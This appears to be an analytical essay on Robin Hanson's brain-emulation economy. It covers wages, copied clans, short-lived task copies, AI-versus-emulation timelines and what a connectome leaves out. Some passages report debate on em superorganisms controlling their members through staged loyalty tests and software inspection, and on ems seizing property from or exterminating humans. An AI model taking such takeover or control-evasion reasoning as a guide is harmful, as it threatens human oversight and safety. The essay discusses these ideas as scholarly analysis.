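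This is a reasonable answer to the claim that faster growth is impossible, but it does not support a particular speed. Hanson conceded this in 2012, when a questioner asked whether such rapid change would tear society apart. He said that the economy can grow only as fast as people can handle the change, and that he would predict slower growth if they could not adapt. Manufactured labour would remove one limit on growth, and the economy would then grow as fast as the next limit allowed. Neither machine shops nor the transition to farming shows how fast that would be.

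### A few hundred people, copied billions of times

If copies of one trained worker can fill any number of jobs, employers have little reason to copy the second best. In 2012 Hanson guessed that most ems would descend from about 300 people. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and tend to be conscientious, married, religious early risers. Most are at their peak working age, a subjective 50 or more. Children are rare because copying a trained adult costs less than raising a child.

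The first people scanned might keep their advantage, because they would have more experience and a proven record by the time rivals arrived. Hanson concluded from this in 1994 that delaying emulation would make the outcome more unequal. If governments delayed it while computers kept getting cheaper, the first ems could multiply and speed up even more quickly once they arrived.

Hanson expects everyone to know each of the main clans by a single name. An em meeting a particular John for the first time would already know what Johns are like. Members of a clan would borrow money and bargain over wages together, and they would answer for one another's crimes. A lender could refuse loans to a whole clan after one copy deliberately defaulted, which would give members a reason to police one another.

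Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related ems ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Extracts in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, describe how a group could keep its members loyal by testing them in staged situations and examining their software directly. It would also delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the same saved state, so that the copy's values had no time to drift. Such a group could also fight on terms no human society would accept. Shulman imagined a first strike that destroys the enemy, after which retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. To a superorganism this would be no worse than the ordinary deletion and replacement of its members. He thought superorganisms would increase the risk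 that human values are overridden, but might also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

Hanson replied that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow, and are stronger in a team than in a nation. A group that only ran brief copies of one central em would adapt less well to varied work, because nobody could merge what separate copies had learned. He also thought property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits Shulman described. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

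These are good reasons to doubt that one clan would absorb the world, though Hanson accepts that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's. The reasons are weaker against Shulman's example of war. Contracts can settle who gives up hardware when money runs out, but the attacker in that example gains its advantage because its members do not much mind dying, and Hanson's economy would select for a similar attitude.

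### Copies made for a single task

An em can copy itself, give the copy a job and let it end when the job is done. Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs, and expects them to do most of the work in the em economy. They reduce costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn is lost when they end. Many would last about a subjective hour, because people tire. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson says people lose about 0.1 per cent of their mental performance per minute of work and recover it ten times as quickly when they rest.

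Hanson's 2012 example is a plumber who remembers working two hours a day. Each morning his employer makes a thousand copies of him, and each copy does a two-hour job. All but one then end. The survivor has the rest of the day free and is copied the next morning, so every copy starts its job remembering an easy life. But if his day has 24 hours, the copies together spend 2,000 hours on plumbing and 22 on everything else, so work takes up about 99 per cent of their time.

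A large software project could use copies differently. One developer designs the main modules, then splits into copies that each take charge of one module. Those copies split again to write the smaller parts. As the parts pass their tests, most of the copies end, leaving a single developer who has overseen the whole system.

The arrangement depends on how a spur feels about ending when its hour is up. Hanson compares ending to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much, and he expects people who see it this way to outcompete those who see it as death. To make it easier, he suggests that employers could copy whole teams of friends and end them together, or retire ems to a thousandth of their working speed, at roughly a thousandth of the cost, instead of ending them.

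Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who otherwise accepts most of the scenario, expects this to go much further. Employers could give ems simulated stimulants that act on chosen parts of the brain, with no bodily side effects and a saved copy ready if something went wrong. They could also control the brain's reward centres so that a worker wanted only to do the task at hand, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. He expects competition to keep removing human traits until the economy resembles the "Ascended Economy" he associates with the philosopher Nick Land, in which companies run by algorithms trade with each other and serve no human purpose.

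Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits have uses, though he offers no assurance about the long term. Breaks make people more productive whatever their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend to relationships and office politics often do better than those who think only about the immediate task, and love and sex help people form relationships. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes a great deal, is the sort of person employers would want to copy almost unchanged.

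Hanson's examples fit managers and writers better than plumbers on a two-hour job. A spur that lasts only a few hours gains little from office politics, and if it gets tired, its employer can start a rested copy. Since Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, his defence of human traits applies best to the smaller number of ems who live on and train. His wage prediction also assumes 1,000 useful mental tweaks, so he cannot rule out every change that Alexander fears.

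### Fast bosses and dense cities

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so employers can match speed to the job. He takes 1,000 times human speed as typical, with managers and programmers faster. In his 2012 talk he described a firm of 341 people in which every four workers have a boss, every four bosses have a boss of their own, and so on. The top 21 managers spend much of their time meeting one another. One em running 21 times faster could do all their jobs and skip the meetings. Fast ems would have higher status. An em could take what feels like a day off and be back at work two minutes later.

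Speed also limits how far apart ems can work. A conversation in virtual reality feels natural if signals can travel there and back within a person's reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For an em running s times faster than a human, and signals that travel at the speed of light c, the greatest distance is:

d = (c × 0.1 seconds) / 2s ≈ 15,000 km / s

The distance over which ems can talk without a noticeable signal delay shrinks as they run faster. It covers much of the Earth at human speed, but only around 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 15 kilometres at 1,000 times, and about one metre at 16 million times. Ems who want to deal with many others at high speed therefore have to crowd their hardware together. Since they can meet without moving their brains, traffic would not limit a city's size as it does now. Hanson predicts a few huge, hot cities, with the fastest ems mostly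 near the centre and cooling pipes taking up about half the volume.

Caplan objected in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, that telecommuting has done little to make cities larger, and that virtual beings lose most of the social reasons for living near other people. He may well be right about ems running at human speed, because they could meet from almost anywhere. But at a thousand times that speed, colleagues 1,500 kilometres apart would wait about ten subjective seconds for each reply, so the case for dense cities depends on how fast ems usually run.

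### Humans living on capital

Biological humans could not earn a living once ems did the same jobs for the price of their hardware. They could still own land, shares and other assets, which Hanson expects to grow in value with the economy. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Humans' total wealth would grow greatly even as their share of the world's wealth shrank.

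A person with no assets would have neither wages nor investment income. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify and suggested letting them exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that, counted per person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

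Humans would also have to keep their fortunes. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, who no longer produce much but whom others rarely rob or kill, partly because doing so would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on. He therefore recommends that ems and humans share the same laws, markets and social ties. Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one calendar year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be about 40 per cent. This assumes the risk is constant and independent across generations, though Caplan thinks it would probably rise as ems developed an identity of their own. Hanson said he was offering a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After the two debated the question in 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating humanity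 within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

Caplan's two criticisms imply opposite outcomes for humans. He thinks humans will stay in charge and become extremely rich if ems are as docile as he expects. The danger he describes arises only if ems are as human as Hanson believes.

### Copied workers that were never human

Hanson's arguments about wages and growth do not depend on emulated brains. He first made them in 2012 about robots in general, meaning any factory-made machine that can replace people in most jobs and whose software can be copied. The example of the lawyers works for any kind of extra worker that costs $10,000 a year. With synthetic AI, the fall in wages would be simpler, because employers would not have to find somebody willing to live on that amount. But for wages to fall, the machines would have to replace people almost completely. If lawyers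 still had to do part of the job, cheap AI for the rest could make each lawyer more valuable.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* applies the growth argument to AI that can replace human labour in both production and research. Before about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. The argument explains why growth might accelerate again without assuming that history moves in regular jumps, but it requires AI to replace researchers as well as other workers.

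Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income in an em economy, because ems are workers who have to be paid, even if many then repay loans. A synthetic AI, unlike an em, need not receive a wage, so its earnings would go to its owner. In 1994 Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work except pleasure.

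Much of the social detail would disappear if the workers were synthetic AIs instead of ems. There would be no clans descended from exceptional people, and no reason to expect marriage, religion or pride in one's work. Employers could still make copies for a single task and run some of them faster than others. Shulman's argument would also still apply, because it depends on workers being cheap to copy. He made it about intelligent programs in general in a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Hanson's hope for biological humans would be weaker, because it relies partly on ems keeping social ties to them, and synthetic AIs would have no human past in which to form those ties.

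## The case that artificial intelligence arrives first

Hanson's em society requires emulation to arrive before synthetic AI takes the same jobs. One argument against that order is that brain research could produce AI first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the Oxford roadmap, made this argument in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation. Like Hanson, he thought emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. However, he expected efforts to emulate brains to "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. Neuromorphic AI uses principles taken from the brain without reproducing its biology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, argued much the same.

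### Why partial knowledge might be enough

An emulation needs correct rules for every kind of neuron and synapse, plus a scan of a whole brain. Someone designing brain-inspired AI might need only one good idea, such as the rule for how connections change when an animal learns, and could try it in software without scanning anything. Bostrom noted that by 2014 researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network, learns from reward and processes perception in a hierarchy. He thought a few more such principles might be enough. He also expected cruder emulations to come before faithful ones and to produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

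Hanson argued that brain circuits are too tangled to teach designers much, in reply to readers who expected ems to invent AI within hours. His argument is stronger for a finished scan, which somebody has to interpret, than for learning rules, which an emulation project must write down explicitly before its model can learn. An AI company could test such a rule the same week, although a rule that works in living tissue might be useless outside it.

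AI is also easier to fund. Companies can sell unfinished AI and spend the revenue on the next version, but Hanson accepts that an almost-complete emulation would be worth little, so emulation needs patient funders until the end. In a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong user djbinder estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, with funding probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Similar spending would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but djbinder doubts that anyone will provide it before advanced AI arrives.

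Some people who would like ems to come first have treated the order as something they could influence. In a talk on their joint work, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman asked whether emulation could be made to come first as a safety strategy.

### How engineers built today's AI

The AI systems of 2026 owe little to recent brain research. An appendix to the memo sorts twenty advances in machine learning by how much neuroscience contributed to them. Only two show a strong influence: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters all over a picture. Five show a weak influence. The other thirteen show none, and they include three that language models depend on:

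- backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly
- the transformer, the network design behind most language models
- training on human ratings of a model's answers

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the appendices, and some entries are debatable. For example, the list dates "mixture of experts" to 2017, but researchers described the method in 1991. The overall pattern would hold after many such corrections, because thirteen of the twenty advances date from 2011 or later and none of those shows a strong influence.

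Neuroscience has also taken ideas from AI. In 1988, Richard Sutton drew on behavioural psychology and mathematics to develop temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from errors in predicted reward. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons matched the algorithm. Gershman argues in a 2024 paper that in the standard examples, ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience.

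Bostrom therefore looks right that AI would arrive before emulation, but wrong about why. Another route he described in 2014, in which large amounts of computing power partly replace insight, is closer to what happened, although his example was genetic algorithms (programs that evolve by variation and selection). This is worse for Hanson's scenario than the spillover would have been. If AI had needed clues from the brain, slow progress in neuroscience would have held back both technologies, but AI companies went ahead without waiting for it.

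### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

If partial knowledge of the brain does help AI, paying for emulation research brings AI forward too. The memo puts the effect of an extra $100 million at about one day. Suppose AI is T years away, neuroscience supplies a fraction s of the remaining progress, and the world spends N dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience. The extra money adds a fraction $100 million / (N × T) to that research, so AI arrives sooner by:

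s × T × $100 million / (N × T) = s × $100 million / N years

The waiting time T cancels out, leaving two numbers to estimate.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The multiplication is correct, but the original table labels its last row as the gain "per year of AI timeline", which would make the gain eight days if AI is ten years away. This contradicts the derivation, in which the waiting time cancels out. The memo is also inconsistent about neuroscience spending. This calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but other passages give $0.5 billion and $2 billion to $4 billion for roughly the same research. The inconsistency matters little, because the central estimate stays between about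 a quarter of a day and about two days across all these figures.

The 3 per cent estimate for neuroscience's share matters more. It comes partly from the list of twenty advances and partly from comparing budgets, on the assumption that AI companies would spend much more on neuroscience if it helped them much. But companies often neglect basic research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves, so their budgets are a poor guide to its value. djbinder also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that a sudden discovery in neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings AI forward by five years, which would raise neuroscience's share to 10 per cent.

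*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems on the way to emulation would be bad, because copying some of the brain's capabilities is much easier than copying the whole brain. On this view, emulation research is much more likely than other neuroscience to produce something AI companies can use, so its share of spending understates its effect. The one-day estimate treats all the relevant neuroscience as equally useful. Under the sudden-discovery assumptions, this gives a $100 million project about a 1 in 700 chance of finding the missing idea. If the chance were 1 in 100, the gain would be 18 days.

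### What AI could do by 2026

Hanson extrapolated from expert opinion that synthetic AI would take two to four centuries. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides the clearest measure to set against that forecast. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure cannot show how much further the best models have gone.

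A task that takes 16 hours is still much smaller than a job, and a worker who failed half the time would need close supervision. The tasks are also mostly in software, where success is unusually easy to check, and the measure does not cover robotics.

Progress in language is harder to reconcile with Hanson's survey. Extrapolating Henry Kautz's 2016 answer at a constant rate put human-level language ability near the end of the twenty-second century. Ten years later that looks much too late, even if people disagree about what models still lack. Programs trained in broadly the same way also write software, answer scientific questions and describe pictures, which is the strongest kind of evidence against Hanson's extrapolation.

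AI has also begun to do part of the work of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) draws on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much more productive AI made them at coding. Their answers rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three and a half doublings. The update's forecast assumes that this gain will grow more slowly, doubling every five months, partly because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees may well overestimate how much their own company's product helps them, but a constant bias would not explain so large a rise.

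Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. The same update cites a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. The two figures could both be right. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, so the researcher works 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Experiments also need computing power, which more productive researchers cannot supply.

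So far the wider record does not show AI improving itself at an ever faster rate, which should make its yearly gains keep growing. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on that index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the yearly gain has not kept growing.

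Forecasters disagree about what follows, and some change their minds quickly. AI Futures Project, a group that publishes quarterly forecasts, reported in early 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that many experts lengthened their forecasts during 2025, but that expert opinion shifted back toward earlier dates within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

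Even slower forecasts are far from Hanson's. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median date of 2050. The institute thinks its experts are probably underestimating progress.

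The panel's date of 2050 leaves some room for emulation to come first. In the memo, djbinder claims that forecasts for the two technologies hardly overlap, but this relies on djbinder's own expectation of human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. djbinder also quotes Schons's optimistic forecast of a first human emulation by the late 2040s, though Schons allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. djbinder takes this forecast to mean a generic brain run as a frozen model, which could not learn a job.

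### What Hanson has said since language models appeared

Hanson distrusts impressive AI demonstrations because they once misled him. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about new AI programs, concluded that machines must be close to human ability, and left for Silicon Valley. He tells this story in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* to explain why GPT-3 and DALL-E did not persuade him. He wrote that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that each time many people thought human-level AI was near. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, with wide uncertainty, and he offered to bet that it would not arrive within thirty years. He counted emulations as a kind of AI, so the date covers whichever technology gets there first.

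His estimates elsewhere vary. After a conversation with him, Bergal (2019) reported in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several. The notes for his later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution list a chapter called "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". The podcast wrote that heading, which may describe a window of opportunity rather than a forecast. The preceding chapter covers a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, and a later one discusses reaching human-level AI within the next thousand years. Hanson may therefore have meant that human-level AI will arrive either before the pause or after it.

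Hanson remains interested in ems, and in 2026 he spoke about the scenario at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, under the title of his book. He is much less worried about sudden change than many AI researchers are. Richard Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson told him the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world is below 1 per cent.

Together, these statements imply that human-level machines of any kind are most likely several generations away, with emulation slightly ahead of language models. This claim is more modest than the book's forecast that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

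Hanson prefers to judge progress by pay. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines earn more than computers, and computers earn more than AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of pay became high, but he wrote that it had long been very low and was rising very slowly. It is no longer rising slowly. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent in 2026, a rate that would push it above the output of the whole world within two years. The share is still low, since Reuters, citing a source in August 2026, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, less than a tenth of one per cent of world output.

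Revenue is a useful check on AI demonstrations, since customers stop paying for programs that do not work. But revenue lags behind ability, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. If competition makes AI very cheap, AI could also do a large share of the world's work while earning a small share of the world's income.

### How soon emulation could follow advanced AI

If AI comes first, it could help finish emulation. The memo assumes that superintelligent AI would remove every obstacle that does not involve physical work. For example, it would trace neurons through the images without human help and choose the most informative experiments. Three slow steps would remain, and each would have to produce results before the next could be trusted.

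| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Neurons grown in the laboratory need one to three months to mature, and the work takes two to four batches |
| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Researchers scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the animal's |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Technicians prepare, stain and image the tissue, and software reconstructs the wiring |

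The mouse test has to come after the first step because a scan is useless without rules for running it. It also has to come before the human scan because that scan destroys the brain, so technicians could not scan it again if they later found they had missed an important molecule.

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives a very optimistic total of about six months, slightly below that range, and says that more than a year is more realistic. Its summary, however, says "several years". That would make sense if the method needed repeated attempts or tests on monkeys, but the memo includes no calculation for it.

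Better simulation could shorten the first step by letting AI derive the rules from a model of the molecules in a synapse instead of from lab-grown neurons. At present, one simulated measurement would cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million, against $30 to $100 in the laboratory. AI could make simulation much cheaper by inventing better algorithms, but it could not make cells mature faster. If a single batch of real neurons were enough to check the simulated rules, the whole sequence would take about five to eleven months.

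Other assumptions make the schedule look too short. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, so scanning it in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. To build the rest during the earlier steps, they would have to produce roughly one to three centuries' worth of current output in 5 to 16 months. The figure of 16,000 also assumes a microscope that combines the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another, which nobody has yet demonstrated at this scale.

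The appendix contains at least one clear error. A one-millimetre block of tissue, expanded sixteen-fold in each direction, would measure 16 millimetres across and fill about four millilitres, not the 16 centimetres and four litres stated. The laboratory would have about 26 litres of gel in progress at a time, not the appendix's 25 to 30 cubic metres. The work would therefore need less space but take the same number of months, because the time depends on chemistry, imaging and cell growth.

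The schedule also leaves little time to test the finished human emulation. Checking that an emulated person still learns and reasons normally after a year of experience would take a year if the emulation ran at real-time speed. The schedule starts only once AI can do all non-physical work. The first AI that matches people at most jobs might not be able to do that, so the wait for emulation could be longer. Employers could already copy AI workers during that wait.

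Funding emulation research before more capable AI arrives would save little time. djbinder estimates that $100 million would bring the first human emulation forward by at most about nine days, because the AI would soon redo or replace most of the earlier work.

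## How much of a brain has to be copied

Emulating a brain requires knowing which of its features to copy. Neuroscientists who build models from connectomes, which are maps of a brain's wiring, generally accept that the wiring alone is not enough to run a model. Optimists expect to work out most of the missing parameters from the wiring and a modest number of recordings. Sceptics reply that the same wiring is compatible with many kinds of behaviour, and that nobody has measured most of the properties that would distinguish between them.

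### What a connectome leaves out

Nearly every connectome detailed enough to show synapses comes from electron microscopes, which show shapes but very little chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the images reveal little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases or which receptors detect it. The neurotransmitter and receptors determine whether a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, and they also affect how strong the synapse is. Counting synapses gives only a rough idea of how strongly two neurons are connected, because one strong synapse can outweigh several weak ones.

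The images also don't show where a neuron's ion channels are, the pores that let electric current through the cell membrane. Two neurons with the same shape and inputs can have different channels, so one may respond to a steady input with single spikes while the other fires in bursts.

Some signals do not follow the wiring. Neurons release chemicals that diffuse beyond the synapse and change how other cells behave. These chemicals include hundreds of neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules). The brain has no specific mechanism for clearing neuropeptides, so their effects can last much longer than an ordinary synaptic signal. In the worm, such chemicals help explain why measured signals often differ from what the wiring predicts.

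A connectome also records a single moment, so it shows the connections that learning has produced so far but not the rules by which new experiences will change them.

Even with excellent wiring data, a modeller therefore has to choose many numbers. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) calls realistic models of spiking neurons "necessarily underconstrained" for this reason, and uses basic requirements on the network's activity to narrow the choice.

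### Different settings, same rhythm

The best-known example of the problem comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where a few dozen neurons drive the muscles that grind and filter food. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modeled part of this circuit as three cells that fire in a repeating order. They ran more than 20 million versions of the model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells, and found that very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

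Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and it matters for emulation. In a hypothetical example, neurons A and B each have ten input synapses, so they look identical in a connectome.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in voltage needed to fire | 20 millivolts | 10 millivolts |
| Rise caused by each active synapse | 2 millivolts | 1 millivolt |
| Active synapses needed to fire | 10 | 10 |
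| Active synapses needed after a drug raises the voltage by 5 millivolts | 8 | 5 |

Nobody could tell A from B by their wiring or by when they normally fire, because the difference appears only when something disturbs them. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same difficulty in rhythm circuits with fixed wiring. Neurons with very different settings can behave alike in isolation but respond to the same disturbance in highly variable and unpredictable ways.

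Degeneracy partly helps emulation, because a model can reproduce the original's normal activity without having its exact settings. But an em fitted only to normal activity might react wrongly to bad news, a sleepless night or an unfamiliar job. Modellers also cannot easily tell when they have found real degeneracy. *Statistical data assimilation for estimating electrophysiology simultaneously with connectivity* (2017) points out that a fitting procedure may fail to find a unique answer because the procedure is flawed or because the living network really has several equivalent settings. It suggests looking for sets of workable settings and for rules that link them. In the table, the rule is that the voltage needed to fire is ten times the effect of one synapse. Such a rule would greatly narrow the search, but a modeller copying a particular brain would still have to find out whether it contained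 A or B.

### Fast signals and slow learning

How much modellers know depends heavily on how quickly the process happens.

| Timescale | What changes | How modellers represent it | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Equations for the membrane and its ion channels | Well tested in single cells |
| Up to several seconds | Synapses weaken or strengthen with recent use | A supply that runs down and refills | Simple models fit many experiments |
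| Minutes to days | Synapses change strength lastingly | Rules based on spike timing or calcium | Tested mainly in isolated tissue |
| Days and longer | Synapses form and disappear | Usually left out | Poorly understood |

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron treats the cell membrane as a leaky container of electric charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + R × I

Here V is the voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations add the ion channels and reproduce the shape of each spike. A compartment model applies these equations to each part of the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five parts may often be enough, and finer models need more computing power.

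Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram modelled how a synapse changes over seconds by treating it as having a limited supply of resources. If each spike uses half of what remains, three spikes in quick succession release 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent of the full supply, and the synapse recovers after a rest. This model fits much of the experimental data, which supports the idea that a short rule can replace a synapse's detailed chemistry on this timescale.

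Learning is harder. A widely used rule makes the change in a synapse's strength depend on which neuron fires first:

- If the sending neuron fires a time t before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by A × e<sup>−t/τ</sup>.
- If it fires a time t afterwards, the synapse weakens by B × e<sup>−t/τ</sup>.

In this rule τ is tens of milliseconds, so only nearly simultaneous spikes have much effect. The basic rule does not explain why the change in a synapse's strength also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. More elaborate rules, which count several spikes at once or track the calcium entering the cell, reproduce laboratory results better, but researchers do not know whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. The microscopes that show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to look at the same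 synapse twice.

### Why a frozen model could seem normal for a while

Most large brain models avoid this problem by leaving out lasting changes. Such a model can still include changes that fade within seconds. If its wiring and fast signals were right, it could in principle understand a question, draw on memories already stored in its connections and give a sensible answer.

A model whose connections could not change would have no record of a conversation once the resulting activity had died down. Hanson's em plumber, whose copies mostly last only two hours, still has to remember which valve he closed an hour ago. Even the shortest-lived workers in Hanson's economy therefore need connections that change over minutes and hours.

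An em with working but slightly inaccurate learning rules might do better at first and then drift. Suppose each repetition of an experience strengthened a synapse by 1 per cent more than it should. If nothing corrected the error, after 100 repetitions the synapse would be 2.7 times as strong as it should be. Living brains have processes that keep activity within bounds, and a good emulation would copy them. Whether these processes would correct errors of this kind depends on how accurately researchers had modelled them.

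Evidence from drugs, sleep and genetics suggests that modest chemical differences can change how a person feels and learns. SSRI antidepressants alter emotional responses, and benzodiazepine sedatives impair the formation of new memories. Lack of sleep disrupts the processes that make memories last. Researchers have linked a small variation in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in how people think. An em with similar errors in its simulated brain chemistry might talk sensibly and recognise its family, but become more anxious or forgetful than the original, or come to care about different things.

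This evidence does not isolate the learning rules, because drugs also alter fast signalling. Benzodiazepines, for example, strengthen the signals that stop neurons from firing. The evidence also suggests that the damage is limited, since people who take antidepressants or carry a different form of COMT hold jobs, and their friends still recognise them. Errors of that size would therefore matter less for an em that only had to do a job than for one whose employer relied on it to keep a particular person's character. But an emulation's errors could be much larger, or of a kind that no living brain has had to cope with.

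### Brains tolerate noise, but errors can be systematic

Optimists, including Hanson, reply that brains cannot depend on every detail, since they work despite constant random disturbance. People who lose a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak.

The reply is strongest for random errors. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and the model gets each of them wrong by about 20 per cent, some too high and some too low. The errors mostly cancel, leaving the total wrong by only about 0.2 per cent:

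20% / √10,000 = 0.2%

But if the rule for one type of synapse is wrong and makes all the inputs 20 per cent too strong, the total is also 20 per cent too high. Tolerance of noise does not protect an emulation against a mistake repeated throughout the brain. Recovery from injury is also an imperfect comparison, because the surviving tissue still has working plasticity and can partly relearn what the patient has lost.

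A brain scan can reveal more about how neurons function than a diagram of their connections suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues point to a 2021 experiment in which Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. The size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Modellers could use this relationship to estimate strengths across a whole scan, although they would first need many similar measurements from other kinds of synapse. They could not infer from size how a synapse responds to a diffusing chemical or how it will change with experience.

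### Fitting the missing numbers

Modellers can also choose the missing numbers by adjusting them until the model behaves like the recorded brain. They used to do this by hand, and later had software try many combinations and keep the most successful. Newer simulators adjust all the numbers together by backpropagation, the way AI companies train neural networks.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied when such fitting works. One simulated network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. They gave a second network, the student, the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring alone often did not determine how a network doing a particular task would behave. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, according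 to the summary of their 2024 seminar on World Wide. Their theory also helps researchers choose which neurons to record.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp, Turaga and colleagues, 2024) makes a more optimistic case. It uses the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system to predict neural activity, and finds that this is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in every species that researchers have examined. If each neuron in a group of 1,000 connects to only ten others, a wiring diagram shows that about 99 per cent of the possible connections have a strength of zero, which leaves far fewer strengths to find.

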